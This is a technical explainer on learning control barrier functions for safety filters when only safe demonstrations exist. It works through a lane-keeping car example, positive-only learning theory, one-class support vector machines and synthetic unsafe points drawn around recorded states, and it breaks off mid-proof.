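# Generating unsafe counterexamples when only safe demonstrations are available

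## Barrier functions and the missing unsafe labels

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep machines such as cars, drones and walking robots out of states they must avoid. A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of the system, zero or more if the state is permitted and negative if it is not. From every permitted state, some available action keeps the machine in permitted states. A small program running beside the ordinary controller can check each proposed action against the function and correct any that would lead to a forbidden state. Wieland and Allgöwer proposed a first version in 2007. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gave it the form now in general use.

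Such a function is hard to find. Where engineers know both the dynamics and the states to avoid, numerical methods can compute one, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the usual alternative, which is to train a neural network on states labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This gives up the numerical methods' guarantee of correctness. Safe states are easy to collect, because people drive cars and fly drones without accident every day. Unsafe states are harder to collect, since few operators will crash a car to get them, and some failures are hard even to define. Yang and Sibai give the example of tailgating, which a good driver avoids without being able to state exactly which positions and speeds are too close.

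### The lane and the driver

Take a car on a motorway, and a careful driver who holds it in its lane for several hours while a computer records everything. The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers sufficient, together with the driver's input, to predict what the car does next. Ames and colleagues use four for this problem: the sideways distance from the lane centre, the sideways velocity, the heading error and the rate of turn. The *action* $u$ is the steering angle. The *dynamics* are the law that gives the state's rate of change,

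$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $f$ is what the car does if left alone and $g$ is the effect of the steering.

The argument needs only the car's sideways distance $y$ from the lane centre and its sideways speed $v$. The action $a$ is the sideways acceleration that the steering produces, so $\dot{y} = v$ and $\dot{v} = a$. Ames and colleagues let the car's centre move up to 3 feet, about 0.9 m, to either side, because an American lane is 12 feet wide and a typical car is 6 feet wide. They cap sideways acceleration at 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s², because tyre force is limited and the driver has to be comfortable.

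A *safe demonstration* is a recorded run, or a single state-action pair from one, in which the system did not fail. The driver's recordings contain only safe demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) learned a lane-keeping controller in the driving simulator CARLA from safe expert driving through a left turn, and tested it on a course that was not in the training data. They note that almost every car manufacturer records its test drives.

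### Three conditions

Write $h$ for the barrier function and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set to be kept. In the form that Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, give the definition, $h$ must be smooth enough to have a gradient $\nabla h$ and must satisfy

$$h(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x \text{ in } \mathcal{C}, \qquad h(x) < 0 \ \text{ for all } x \text{ outside } \mathcal{C},$$

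$$\text{and for every } x \text{ some allowed } u \text{ gives } \ \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side of the last line is the rate at which $h$ changes when the system takes action $u$. On the right, $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice is a constant times $h$. With a constant of 1 per second, a car at $h = 0.4$ may lose at most 0.4 per second, a car at $h = 0.1$ may lose at most 0.1, and a car at $h = 0$ may not lose any. Because $h$ can fall towards zero but cannot cross it, $\mathcal{C}$ is *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside never leaves under the chosen control. Earlier definitions required that $h$ never fall. Ames and colleagues dropped that requirement because it restricts the system needlessly when it is far from the boundary of the set.

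Authors differ on where the rate condition has to hold. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on assembling controllers from parts, still uses essentially the 2016 definition and requires the condition at every state. Castañeda and colleagues point out that the condition only needs to hold on $\mathcal{C}$ to keep the system inside. Requiring it at every state also makes the system recover if it leaves $\mathcal{C}$. Outside $\mathcal{C}$, $h$ is negative, so the bound $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, and any action that meets it increases $h$ towards zero.

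### In the lane and already lost

For the car, the distance left to the line, $h = 0.9 - |y|$, is not a barrier function, even though it has the right sign everywhere. Suppose the car is 0.6 m to the right of centre and sliding further right at 1.5 m/s. Then $h = 0.3$, and it is falling at 1.5 per second, five times the rate the bound permits if the constant in $\alpha$ is 1. Steering affects the car's position only by changing its sideways speed over time, so it cannot change this rate instantly, and no action satisfies the condition.

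A larger constant would hide the problem without fixing it. Stopping a 1.5 m/s slide at 2.94 m/s² takes $1.5^2/(2\times 2.94)$, or about 0.38 m, and the car has only 0.30 m. The car is still in its lane and has not hit anything, but it will cross the line whatever the driver does.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, distinguish the *geometric safe set* from the set that a barrier function certifies. The geometric safe set contains the states that meet the specification, such as being in the lane, not touching an obstacle, or staying a given distance from the next aircraft. The certified set must lie inside the geometric safe set, and some control must be able to keep it forward invariant. A vehicle approaching an obstacle is in the geometric safe set until it hits the obstacle, but it can be in the certified set only while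 it can still brake in time. Yang and Sibai describe the same boundary in terms of failure. The states from which no control policy can prevent eventual failure form the backward reachable set of the failure states, and the remaining states form the largest set that can be kept forward invariant.

Ames and colleagues obtain a usable barrier function for the lane by subtracting the stopping distance:

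$$h(x) = 0.9 - \operatorname{sgn}(v)\,y - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}, \qquad a_{\max} = 2.94 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The car sliding at 1.5 m/s now scores −0.08. At the same spot and 1.2 m/s it scores +0.06, and at the lane centre it can afford a slide of up to 2.3 m/s. Inside the set the rate condition always has a solution, since steering back at the full 0.3 g makes the rate of change exactly zero. (The formula alone also gives positive values to a car far over the left line and heading back, so Ames and colleagues intersect the set with the lane itself.)

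If a run continues for a long time after a given state, that is evidence that the state was recoverable, because the driver did recover. A clip that stops at 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s contains only in-lane states, but by the last one the car was already bound to leave the lane. Castañeda and colleagues exclude such clips by assuming that their data contain no state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. Whoever collects the data has to ensure this, and the assumption is reasonable with a careful driver and long recordings.

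### The safety filter

Once a barrier function exists, using it is easy. Let $u_{\text{ref}}$ be the action proposed by a *reference controller*, one that pursues the task without regard to safety. The *safety filter* replaces it with the nearest action that meets the rate condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

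The constraint is linear in $u$ and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program. Castañeda and colleagues say a computer can solve it around a thousand times a second.

For the car, suppose $\alpha(h)=h$ and the reference controller outputs no steering correction. Near the centre, sliding right at 0.5 m/s, the car may accelerate to the right at up to 2.1 m/s², so the filter leaves the controller's output unchanged. Near the edge of the safe set, at 0.6 m out and sliding right at 1.2 m/s, the car must accelerate to the left at 2.81 m/s² or more, close to its limit of 2.94 m/s², so the filter replaces the controller's output with 2.81 m/s² to the left.

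The filter assumes that $h$ is correct. If $h$ defines a safe set that the actuators cannot keep the system inside, the program may have no solution when it is needed. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety constraints and actuator limits. If $h$ is positive where it should be negative, the program returns a bad action without reporting an error.

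### Fitting the function, and a constant that fits perfectly

Much of the work on learning barrier functions, according to the survey of the field in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), exploits a border between regions known to be safe and unsafe, while a parallel line of work does without explicit labels. The loss function is much the same in both. Robey and colleagues write it, for a function $h_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, as

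$$\lambda_s \sum_{\text{safe } x_i} \big[\gamma_{\text{safe}} - h_\theta(x_i)\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda_u \sum_{\text{unsafe } x_i} \big[h_\theta(x_i) + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda_d \sum_{(x_i,u_i)} \big[\gamma_{\text{dyn}} - \nabla h_\theta(x_i)\cdot(f(x_i)+g(x_i)u_i) - \alpha(h_\theta(x_i))\big]_+$$

plus a penalty $\|\theta\|^2$ on large parameters. The bracket $[r]_+$ equals $r$ when $r$ is positive and zero otherwise, so each term costs nothing once its inequality holds. The safe term asks for values of at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ on safe points, the unsafe term for values of at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ on unsafe points, and the rate term for the barrier condition with $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ to spare. These three *margins* allow for the gaps between data points, and the weights $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the terms. Castañeda and colleagues and Yang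 and Sibai use the same three terms under other letters.

The rate term is computed on recorded pairs of state and action. The definition requires only that some action satisfy the condition, so it is enough to check the one the driver took. This avoids a search over all actions at every point, but Lindemann and colleagues concede that it can be conservative, since a different action might have met the condition more easily.

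The careful driver's recordings supply plenty of points for the safe term and plenty of pairs for the rate term, but nothing for the unsafe term, which drops out of the loss. A constant function $h(x) = c$ has zero gradient everywhere, so the rate term reduces to $[\gamma_{\text{dyn}} - \alpha(c)]_+$ and the safe term to $[\gamma_{\text{safe}} - c]_+$. Both are zero when $c \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$ and $\alpha(c) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}}$. In a small two-dimensional test problem, Robey and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.1$, $\gamma_{\text{dyn}} = 0.01$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, so the constant 0.1 brings both terms to zero, the lowest value either can take. The parameter penalty does not prevent this solution, because a network can produce the constant with a single bias of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere, for a penalty of 0.01.

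The *learned safe set*, the states where the fitted function is zero or more, is then the entire state space, including the verge and the oncoming traffic. The filter's constraint becomes $0 \ge -0.1$, which every action satisfies, so the filter allows every proposed action. More driving data does not help, because the constant already satisfies every term the data adds. The usual check on held-out data does not expose the fault either, because the constant classifies every held-out safe state correctly.

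Training may not produce the exact constant, because any function that stays above the margin on the recorded states and does not fall too fast along the recorded motions has an equally low loss. Away from the data, the function's sign depends on the network's architecture and starting weights. Adding even one unsafe point constrains that sign. With the margin $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.3$ from the same test problem, the constant 0.1 has a loss of 0.4 at each unsafe point, before weighting. To avoid this loss, the function must cross zero somewhere between the recorded states and the unsafe point.

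The learner therefore needs another source of unsafe points. A *synthetic unsafe point* is a state that a rule labels unsafe although nobody has observed a failure there. Robey and colleagues take theirs from a thin shell around the demonstrated states, while Castañeda and colleagues use the state reached by simulating one step of an action that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to choose. Either rule restricts where the barrier function can cross zero, and the location of that crossing cannot be checked against the driver's recordings.

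### Two errors and their price

The *true safe set* contains the states that are in fact acceptable. For the car, these are the states in the lane from which it can still stay in the lane. Often nobody has written this set down. A fitted function can disagree with it by classifying unsafe states as safe or safe states as unsafe.

A *false safe* is an unsafe state inside the learned safe set, such as the car at 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s with a positive score. It can allow the accident that the filter was meant to prevent. Forward invariance doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the system stays in the learned set, which now includes states that lead the car across the line. In the worst case, the set also includes states beyond the line.

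A *false unsafe* is a safe state outside the learned safe set, and excluding such states can reduce performance. The cruise-control problem in Ames and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. They require a gap to the car ahead of at least 1.8 seconds' travel and derive two barrier functions that respect the braking limit. One gives the largest set the car can be kept inside (ignoring drag), while the other has a simpler formula and a smaller set. For a car at 22 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, if both can brake at 0.25 g, the larger set starts at a gap of about 40 m and the smaller one at about 57 m. Every gap in between is a false unsafe for the smaller set. In their simulations both versions kept the required headway, and the car with the simpler function followed at a greater distance. An extra 17 m is tolerable on an open road, but other cars will merge into the space in heavy traffic.

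A smaller learned safe set leads to more unnecessary corrections. Robey and colleagues warn that poorly chosen margins can leave the set "undesirably small", and Lindemann and colleagues add that it can break into disconnected pieces, which degrades control. If a car's learned set is a narrow tube around the recorded paths, for example, the car is corrected whenever it tries a line that the demonstrator did not drive, even to overtake safely.

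Held-out safe runs also test the function for only one kind of error. A developer can use them to count the safe states it wrongly scores as negative, but not the unsafe states it wrongly scores as safe, because the runs contain no unsafe states. A developer who tunes the synthetic points against held-out driving will therefore have a reason to move them outwards whenever a safe state scores below zero, but never a reason to move them back in.

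## Learning a region from inside examples only, before robotics took it up (1980s to 2000s)

In the 1980s, learning theorists studied how to learn a region without examples from outside it, in a simpler setting with no dynamics or control. The learner sees points drawn at random from inside an unknown region and has to decide which other points belong to it. For the car, the region is the true safe set and the points are the recorded states. Natarajan (1989) noted in *On Learning Sets and Functions* that a learner with no prior knowledge of the region cannot tell whether points it has not seen are inside.

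Inside examples can only show that a candidate region is too small. Suppose the recorder has logged lane positions of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 m. The interval from −0.4 to 0.5 m, the whole width of the road, and the set of just those three positions all contain the logged positions. A fourth position at 0.3 m would eliminate the three-point set, but no position that a careful driver could record would eliminate the whole road.

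The learner therefore needs a restricted list of candidate regions before it starts, and a rule for choosing among those that fit the examples. Natarajan remarks that if the list has only two entries, a single well-chosen example is enough to identify the correct one. This can fail when all the examples come from inside the region, because if one candidate contains the other and the smaller one is correct, every example fits both.

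Valiant's 1984 model founded this branch of the theory. According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026), the learner received only positive examples (points inside the region) but could also make membership queries, asking whether a point it chose was in the region. For a car, a membership query would mean putting the car into a possibly unsafe state to see what happens. Natarajan studied the version without queries.

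### The smallest candidate that fits

Natarajan's *Some Results on Learning* (1989) proves exactly when a cautious learner can learn a region from a feasible number of positive examples. The learner must choose, from a list of candidate regions, one that lies wholly inside the true region. With probability at least $1 - 1/k$, where the user chooses $k$, the chosen region must also miss no more than a share $1/k$ of the cases that come up. A feasible number of positive examples is enough if and only if the logarithm of the list's length grows at most polynomially with the number of bits needed to write down a state, and the list is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two candidates is either empty or another candidate.

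If the set of candidate regions is closed under intersection, then the intersection of all candidates that contain the data is itself a candidate, and the smallest one that fits. The true region is one of the sets intersected, so a learner that chooses this smallest candidate never includes a point outside the true region.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose the overlap of two candidates $f$ and $g$ is not on the list, and all the examples come from that overlap. Either candidate could be the true region, so the learner's answer must lie inside both, and therefore inside the overlap. If the user demands enough accuracy, the answer must also cover the whole overlap, so it equals the overlap, which is not on the list.

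Axis-aligned boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each variable, meet the condition because the overlap of two boxes is either empty or another box. The learner returns the box bounded by the smallest and largest value of each variable in the examples. Suppose a computer stores the car's sideways position and sideways speed with 1,024 possible values each. That allows about 525,000 intervals per variable and about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ boxes, and the base-2 logarithm $d$ of the number of boxes is 38. Natarajan's algorithm needs $k(d \ln 2 + \ln k)$ examples, which is about 3,100 for $k = 100$. A recorder that logs ten states a second collects that many in just over five minutes, but the driver has to record for much longer because the theorem assumes independent draws and states a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same.

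The guarantee holds only if the true region is a box, and for the car it isn't. Suppose the driver once came to rest 0.6 m to the right of centre, and another time crossed the centre moving right at 1.5 m/s. Both states are recoverable. But the smallest box around them also includes the state 0.6 m to the right of centre, moving right at 1.5 m/s, which is unrecoverable and therefore a false safe.

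The developer can avoid this error by making a weaker assumption, that the true set is convex. The smallest set that fits is then the convex hull of the data, the shape that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives the same hull as the safe answer when the candidates are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. The car's recoverable states form a convex set, so the hull of the recorded ones stays inside it. But if there is a pothole in the middle of the lane, and the driver passes it sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the hull covers the pothole.

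### Learners that may overshoot

Natarajan's learner is not allowed to include any point outside the region. Later theorists allowed it to include a few outside points and miss a few inside ones. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known results and closes the main gap in them.

An older result concerns learners that may return any set, not only one of the candidates. Such a learner can return the intersection of all the candidates that contain the inside examples. A fixed number of examples is then enough to reach a given accuracy under every distribution if and only if the family of all finite intersections of candidates has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest collection of points that the family can split in every possible way. Boxes meet this condition, but half-planes do not, because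 their intersections include all convex polygons, and a polygon can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle. No fixed number of inside examples is therefore enough to learn an arbitrary half-plane, so safe positions alone do not locate even a straight kerb running in an unknown direction without some further assumption.

The newer half concerns proper learners, which must return one of the candidate sets. Natarajan conjectured that closure under intersection remains necessary even when some overshoot is allowed. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with an example in which the candidates are $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and every set $\{1, 2, i\}$ with $i \ge 3$. After a sample of many 1s and 2s, the cautious answer is $\{1, 2\}$, which is not a candidate. Their learner picks $i$ at random from $N$ possibilities and returns $\{1, 2, i\}$. The extra element is nearly always wrong, but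 any particular wrong element is chosen with probability at most $1/N$, so the expected error is small.

The general condition has the same form. A list is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite and it satisfies what Ben-David and colleagues call uniform exterior separability. This second property requires that every sample have a collection of fitting candidates, of a size that does not depend on the sample, in which each point that the data do not force inside appears in only a small fraction of the candidates. The result settles a question that had been open since the 1980s. The guarantee is odd for a safety filter, though, because a learner can satisfy it while nearly always including some outside point, as long as the point varies.

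Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra construct a list for which the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute that there is a deterministic proper learner, meaning one that uses no random numbers. This can happen only on an uncountable domain. On any countable domain, such as the set of all states a computer can store, three combinatorial conditions determine whether such a learner exists.

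### A plane pushed away from the origin

Engineers in the 1990s wanted a method for jet engines and network traffic, where nobody could list the candidate regions. They replaced the list with a preference for small, smooth regions that hold most of the data. The best-known such method is the one-class support vector machine, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) described in the report *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* and Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) published under the same title. It looks for a simple region that a new point from the same source will fall outside with probability at most $\nu$, a number fixed in advance.

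An ordinary support vector machine separates two labelled classes by the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. The one-class version has only one class, so it uses the origin as a stand-in for the other. It first maps each state $x$ to a vector $\Phi(x)$ in a space with many more dimensions, chosen so that the inner product of two such vectors is a similarity score. The usual score is the Gaussian kernel $k(x, x') = e^{-\sigma^2\|x - x'\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For $n$ training points the method solves

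$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,b}\ \ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 - b + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge b - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The plane is $w\cdot\Phi(x) = b$, and the learned region is the side away from the origin. A large $b$ and a small $w$ put the plane far from the origin and close to the data. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far point $i$ falls short of the plane, and the last term of the objective penalizes it.

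The solution has the form $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x) - b$, and a point belongs to the region when $f(x) \ge 0$. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$. Every training point outside the region has this maximum weight, so at most $\nu n$ points, a fraction $\nu$ of the training set, can be outside. Because no weight exceeds $1/(\nu n)$, at least $\nu n$ points must have nonzero weight.

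A neural network trained without unsafe labels can fail by learning a constant function, but that function is not a solution here. Far from all the data, every similarity score is close to zero, so $f$ is close to $-b$, which is negative. The method therefore treats any state that does not resemble the recorded ones as outside the region. The kernel parameter $\sigma$ determines what counts as resemblance. A large $\sigma$ breaks the region into islands around individual points, while a small one gives a single broad region that can cover gaps in the data. Two machines with the same $\nu$ but different $\sigma$ can therefore learn very different regions.

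When every demonstration is safe, $\nu$ caps the share of training points that the machine wrongly labels unsafe. An hour of the careful driver's log at ten states a second gives 36,000 points, so with $\nu = 0.01$ the machine may leave up to 360 safe points outside the region. In a jet engine's log, the points left outside might instead be faults that slipped into the record. The method has no corresponding parameter for unsafe points labeled safe. Robot builders still use methods of this family, for instance as failure detectors trained on successful runs.

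### The smallest sphere

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, approached the same problem by drawing the smallest sphere around the data. Their method, support vector data description, finds a centre $a$ and a radius $R$ by solving

$$\min_{a,\,R,\,\xi}\ \ R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Phi(x_i) - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

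Here $C$ corresponds to $1/(\nu n)$. A large $C$ heavily penalizes leaving points out, so the sphere grows to include every point, while a small $C$ lets it shrink and exclude at most $1/C$ points. With the Gaussian kernel, the two methods coincide when $C = 1/(\nu n)$. This kernel gives every $\Phi(x)$ length 1, so all the data lie on a unit sphere centered at the origin. The smallest sphere around the data and the plane furthest from the origin then cut the same cap from that unit sphere.

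A developer who uses a smallest sphere has to justify its explicit preference for the region with the least volume among those that hold most of the data. Nothing about road edges makes that the right choice. Tax and Duin (2001) point out that examples support the boundary from both sides in ordinary classification but from only one side here, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit. To choose $C$ and the kernel width, they drew artificial outliers uniformly from a sphere around the data and counted how many fell inside the learned region. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) also uses real outside examples, when they exist, to tighten the boundary.

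### Artificial outside points set a density threshold

Artificial outliers can also go directly into training. Around 2001, researchers in network intrusion detection gave real records one label and made-up records the other, then trained an ordinary classifier on both. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out what such a classifier learns.

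Let $q$ be the density of the real data and $m$ the density of the reference distribution, from which the artificial points come. Give the real points a share $s$ of the total weight and the artificial ones the remaining $1-s$. By Bayes' rule, a point found at $x$ is real with probability

$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{s\,q(x)}{s\,q(x) + (1-s)\,m(x)}.$$

The best possible classifier labels $x$ as inside when this exceeds one half, which happens exactly when

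$$\frac{q(x)}{m(x)} > \frac{1-s}{s} = \rho.$$

With enough data, a good classifier finds the states where the data density exceeds $\rho$ times the reference density. The artificial points don't have to be anomalous. If the reference distribution is uniform over the road, some of them land in the middle of the lane with the wrong label, but the real points there outweigh them.

The result also gives developers a way to compare methods. Steinwart and colleagues know of no way to measure from unlabelled data alone how far a learned region is from the true density level set, and they doubt that one can exist. The classification error is easy to measure. On held-out points it is

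$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,(\text{share of real points left outside}) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,(\text{share of artificial points let in}),$$

and they prove that this error approaches its minimum exactly when the learned region approaches the level set.

Steinwart and colleagues compared a support vector machine trained on real and artificial points with a one-class support vector machine and two methods that fit normal distributions. On ten-dimensional synthetic data, built to be roughly normal, the fitted normal distributions did best. The machine with artificial points came second at most settings, and the one-class machine was clearly worse at low values of $\rho$. They also tested the methods on 16 months of outgoing traffic from a working computer, summarised in 11,664 hourly records of 12 features. The machine with artificial points and a mixture of normal distributions performed about equally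 well on this data, and both beat the one-class machine at nearly every setting. Steinwart and colleagues admit that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, because the score they used depends on a reference distribution that the method never uses.

Their justification covers artificial points drawn from the chosen reference distribution and weighted to match $\rho$. They warn that other ways of generating points may perform badly. When "anomalous" already has its own meaning, such as an intrusion or a crash, the developer has to guess $m$ and $\rho$, and a classifier can score close to the best possible on the artificial task while doing very poorly on the real one.

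### One driver, two edges

The lane shows how much depends on the guess. Measure lane position in units of half a metre, so that the edge 0.9 m from the centre lies at 1.8, and ignore sideways speed. Suppose the driver's position follows a standard normal density, $q(y) = 0.399\,e^{-y^2/2}$. Draw artificial points uniformly from $[-L, L]$, so that $m = 1/(2L)$, and give both kinds equal weight, so that $\rho = 1$. The learned edge lies where the two densities are equal:

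$$0.399\,e^{-y^2/2} = \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \sqrt{2\ln(0.798\,L)}.$$

| Range of artificial points | Their density | Learned edge | Driver's own states left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 0.1 | ±1.66 | 9.6% |
| −6.3 to 6.3 | 0.079 | ±1.80 | 7.2% |
| −10 to 10 | 0.05 | ±2.04 | 4.2% |
| −100 to 100 | 0.005 | ±2.96 | 0.3% |

With the same driving data, a range from −5 to 5 gives a learned set that stops short of the true edge and excludes safe positions, while a range from −10 to 10 gives one that extends past the edge and includes positions over the line. A range of about ±6.3 gives the right answer, but only someone who already knew the true edge could pick it. Changing the weights also moves the learned edge. With the wider range, putting twice as much weight on the artificial points as on the real ones moves it back to 1.66.

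The held-out score does not help either, because a developer who followed it would reject the true edge, 1.8, on both ranges. On the wider range, a classifier with its edge at 2.04 gets 12.3% of the weighted points wrong, and one with the true edge gets 12.6% wrong. On the narrower range, the learned edge at 1.66 gets 21.4% wrong and the true edge 21.6%.

A fair objection to the example is that a normal curve never reaches zero, so about 7% of this driver's recorded positions lie beyond 1.8. If the demonstrations are all safe, the density should drop to zero at the edge. Past that point $q/m$ is zero whatever the reference distribution, so a flexible classifier with unlimited data would never include an unsafe state. At worst, it would exclude some safe ones.

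Finite data weaken this protection. A few thousand positions, with few near the edge, are not enough to distinguish a sharp cutoff from a gradual fade, and any learner that smooths will put some density past the edge. For example, a normal curve fitted to the recordings after they are cut off at 1.8 has a standard deviation of 0.83. Comparing that curve with the uniform density puts the edge at 1.77 for artificial points on ±10 and at 2.02 for ±20. The false safes therefore return, but at a wider range of artificial points than before.

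The choice of range matters more when there are more state variables. If each of four variables follows a standard normal density and the artificial points fill a four-dimensional cube, the learned sets are balls, with a radius of 3.3 for a cube of half-width 5 and 4.1 for a cube of half-width 10. The larger ball has more than twice the volume of the smaller one. If the range is too narrow to surround the data, there are no artificial points beyond its ends, so the classifier can label everything there safe.

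Theorists have found the same dependence. *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* (1998) holds that learning from positive data is possible only with extra information about the underlying distribution, and proposes supplying unlabelled points, some inside the region and some outside. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) studies how many such points the learner needs. For the car, though, these points would have to include states over the line, and someone would have had to drive over it to collect them.

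Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis replace the unlabelled points with a reference distribution in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025). If that distribution satisfies a smoothness condition relative to the true distribution of all points, inside and outside the region, a learner can handle every family of finite VC dimension, including half-planes, which cannot be learned from positive examples alone. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) adds an efficient algorithm for regions made of several intervals on a line, such as a lane with a pothole in the middle. Whether the smoothness condition holds depends on the states that the system will actually meet, so a developer who draws artificial lane positions from an arbitrary range, such as −10 to 10, has not checked it. Checking it would require knowing how often the car will be in places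 the driver never went, which depends partly on a safety filter that has not been built yet.

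## A shell of artificial unsafe points around the demonstrations (2020)

Robey and colleagues put the artificial unsafe points right beside the data instead of drawing them from a wide range. They treat every state within a small distance of a demonstrated one as safe, label a thin layer just beyond that distance as unsafe, and fit a barrier function that changes sign before it reaches the layer. The developer only has to choose a small distance from the data, which takes less knowledge than specifying the extent of the whole road. They also prove that the filter keeps the system near the demonstrations. To their knowledge, no earlier work had learned barrier functions from data with such a guarantee.

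### Balls around the data and a layer around the balls

The method starts from a list of recorded pairs $(x_i, u_i)$ of state and action, all from states that meet the specification. The pairs need not come from unbroken runs. The developer must also know the dynamics, $f$ and $g$, because the rate condition uses them. Each recorded state becomes the centre of a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and the region $\mathcal{D}$ is the union of these balls without its outer edge:

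$$\mathcal{D} = \operatorname{int}\Big(\bigcup_i \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i) = \{x : \|x - x_i\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

Rosolia and Borrelli had used a similar idea in a controller for repeated tasks, which plans each run to end among states that earlier successful runs visited.

The *shell* $\mathcal{N}$ is the layer of width $\sigma$ around this region:

$$\mathcal{N} = \{x \notin \mathcal{D} : x \text{ lies within } \sigma \text{ of the edge of } \mathcal{D}\}.$$

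Suppose the careful driver drifts 0.25 to 0.35 m to either side, completing a full swing about every six seconds. On a plot of sideways position in metres against sideways speed in metres per second, each swing traces a circle with a radius of 0.25 to 0.35. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and enough recorded swings, $\mathcal{D}$ is a ring with an inner radius of 0.20 and an outer radius of 0.40. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the shell consists of a band just outside the ring, from 0.40 to 0.45, and another just inside it, from 0.15 to 0.20.

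The developer then covers the shell with synthetic unsafe points $x_j$, either on a grid or at random. They must form a *net*, meaning every point of the shell lies within $\bar\epsilon$ of one of them. These points need no recorded action, so nobody has to drive the car into the shell. A few dozen are enough for the ring at $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

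The three terms of the loss function now become requirements. The barrier function must be at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at every shell point and satisfy the rate condition by a margin of at least $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ at every recorded pair. It must also be at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at the recorded states that are far enough from the shell. States closer to the shell are exempt because the function needs room to fall from one margin to the other. The learner chooses the function with the smallest norm that meets all three requirements.

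### Why the function is negative between the shell points

The constraints fix the sign of $h$ at only finitely many shell points, so the car could leave the ring between two of them. The proof rules this out using the Lipschitz constant $L_h$, the largest rate at which $h$ can change per unit of distance. It assumes the net is fine enough that $\bar\epsilon < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L_h$.

Take any point $x$ in the shell. The net contains a point $x_j$ within $\bar\epsilon$ of it, so

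$$h(x) = h(x_j) + \big(h(x) - h(x_j)\big) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L_h\,\|x - x_j\| \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L_h\,\bar\epsilon < 0.$$

The first inequality uses the label at $x_j$ and the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the net, and the last uses the condition on its spacing. For example, suppose the unsafe margin is 0.3 and $h$ changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. At each artificial unsafe point, $h$ is at most −0.3. Every other state in the shell is within 0.05 of one of these points, so $h$ is at most 0.25 higher there, which keeps it at or below −0.05.

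The 2020 version has a small gap in this step. It defines the Lipschitz constant at a shell point as the steepest change within $\epsilon$ of that point, but the proof needs it out to $\bar\epsilon$. In the paper's two-variable test problem, $\bar\epsilon$ is twice $\epsilon$, so the function could in principle rise steeply beyond $\epsilon$, where the constant does not apply. Lindemann and colleagues close the gap a year later by measuring the constant over the full spacing of the net.

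### From the recorded actions to every state in the region

The filter needs a permitted action at every state in $\mathcal{D}$, and the recordings supply one only at the centres of the balls. The same kind of argument covers the rest. Fix a recorded action $u_i$ and consider how well it would do at a nearby state $x$:

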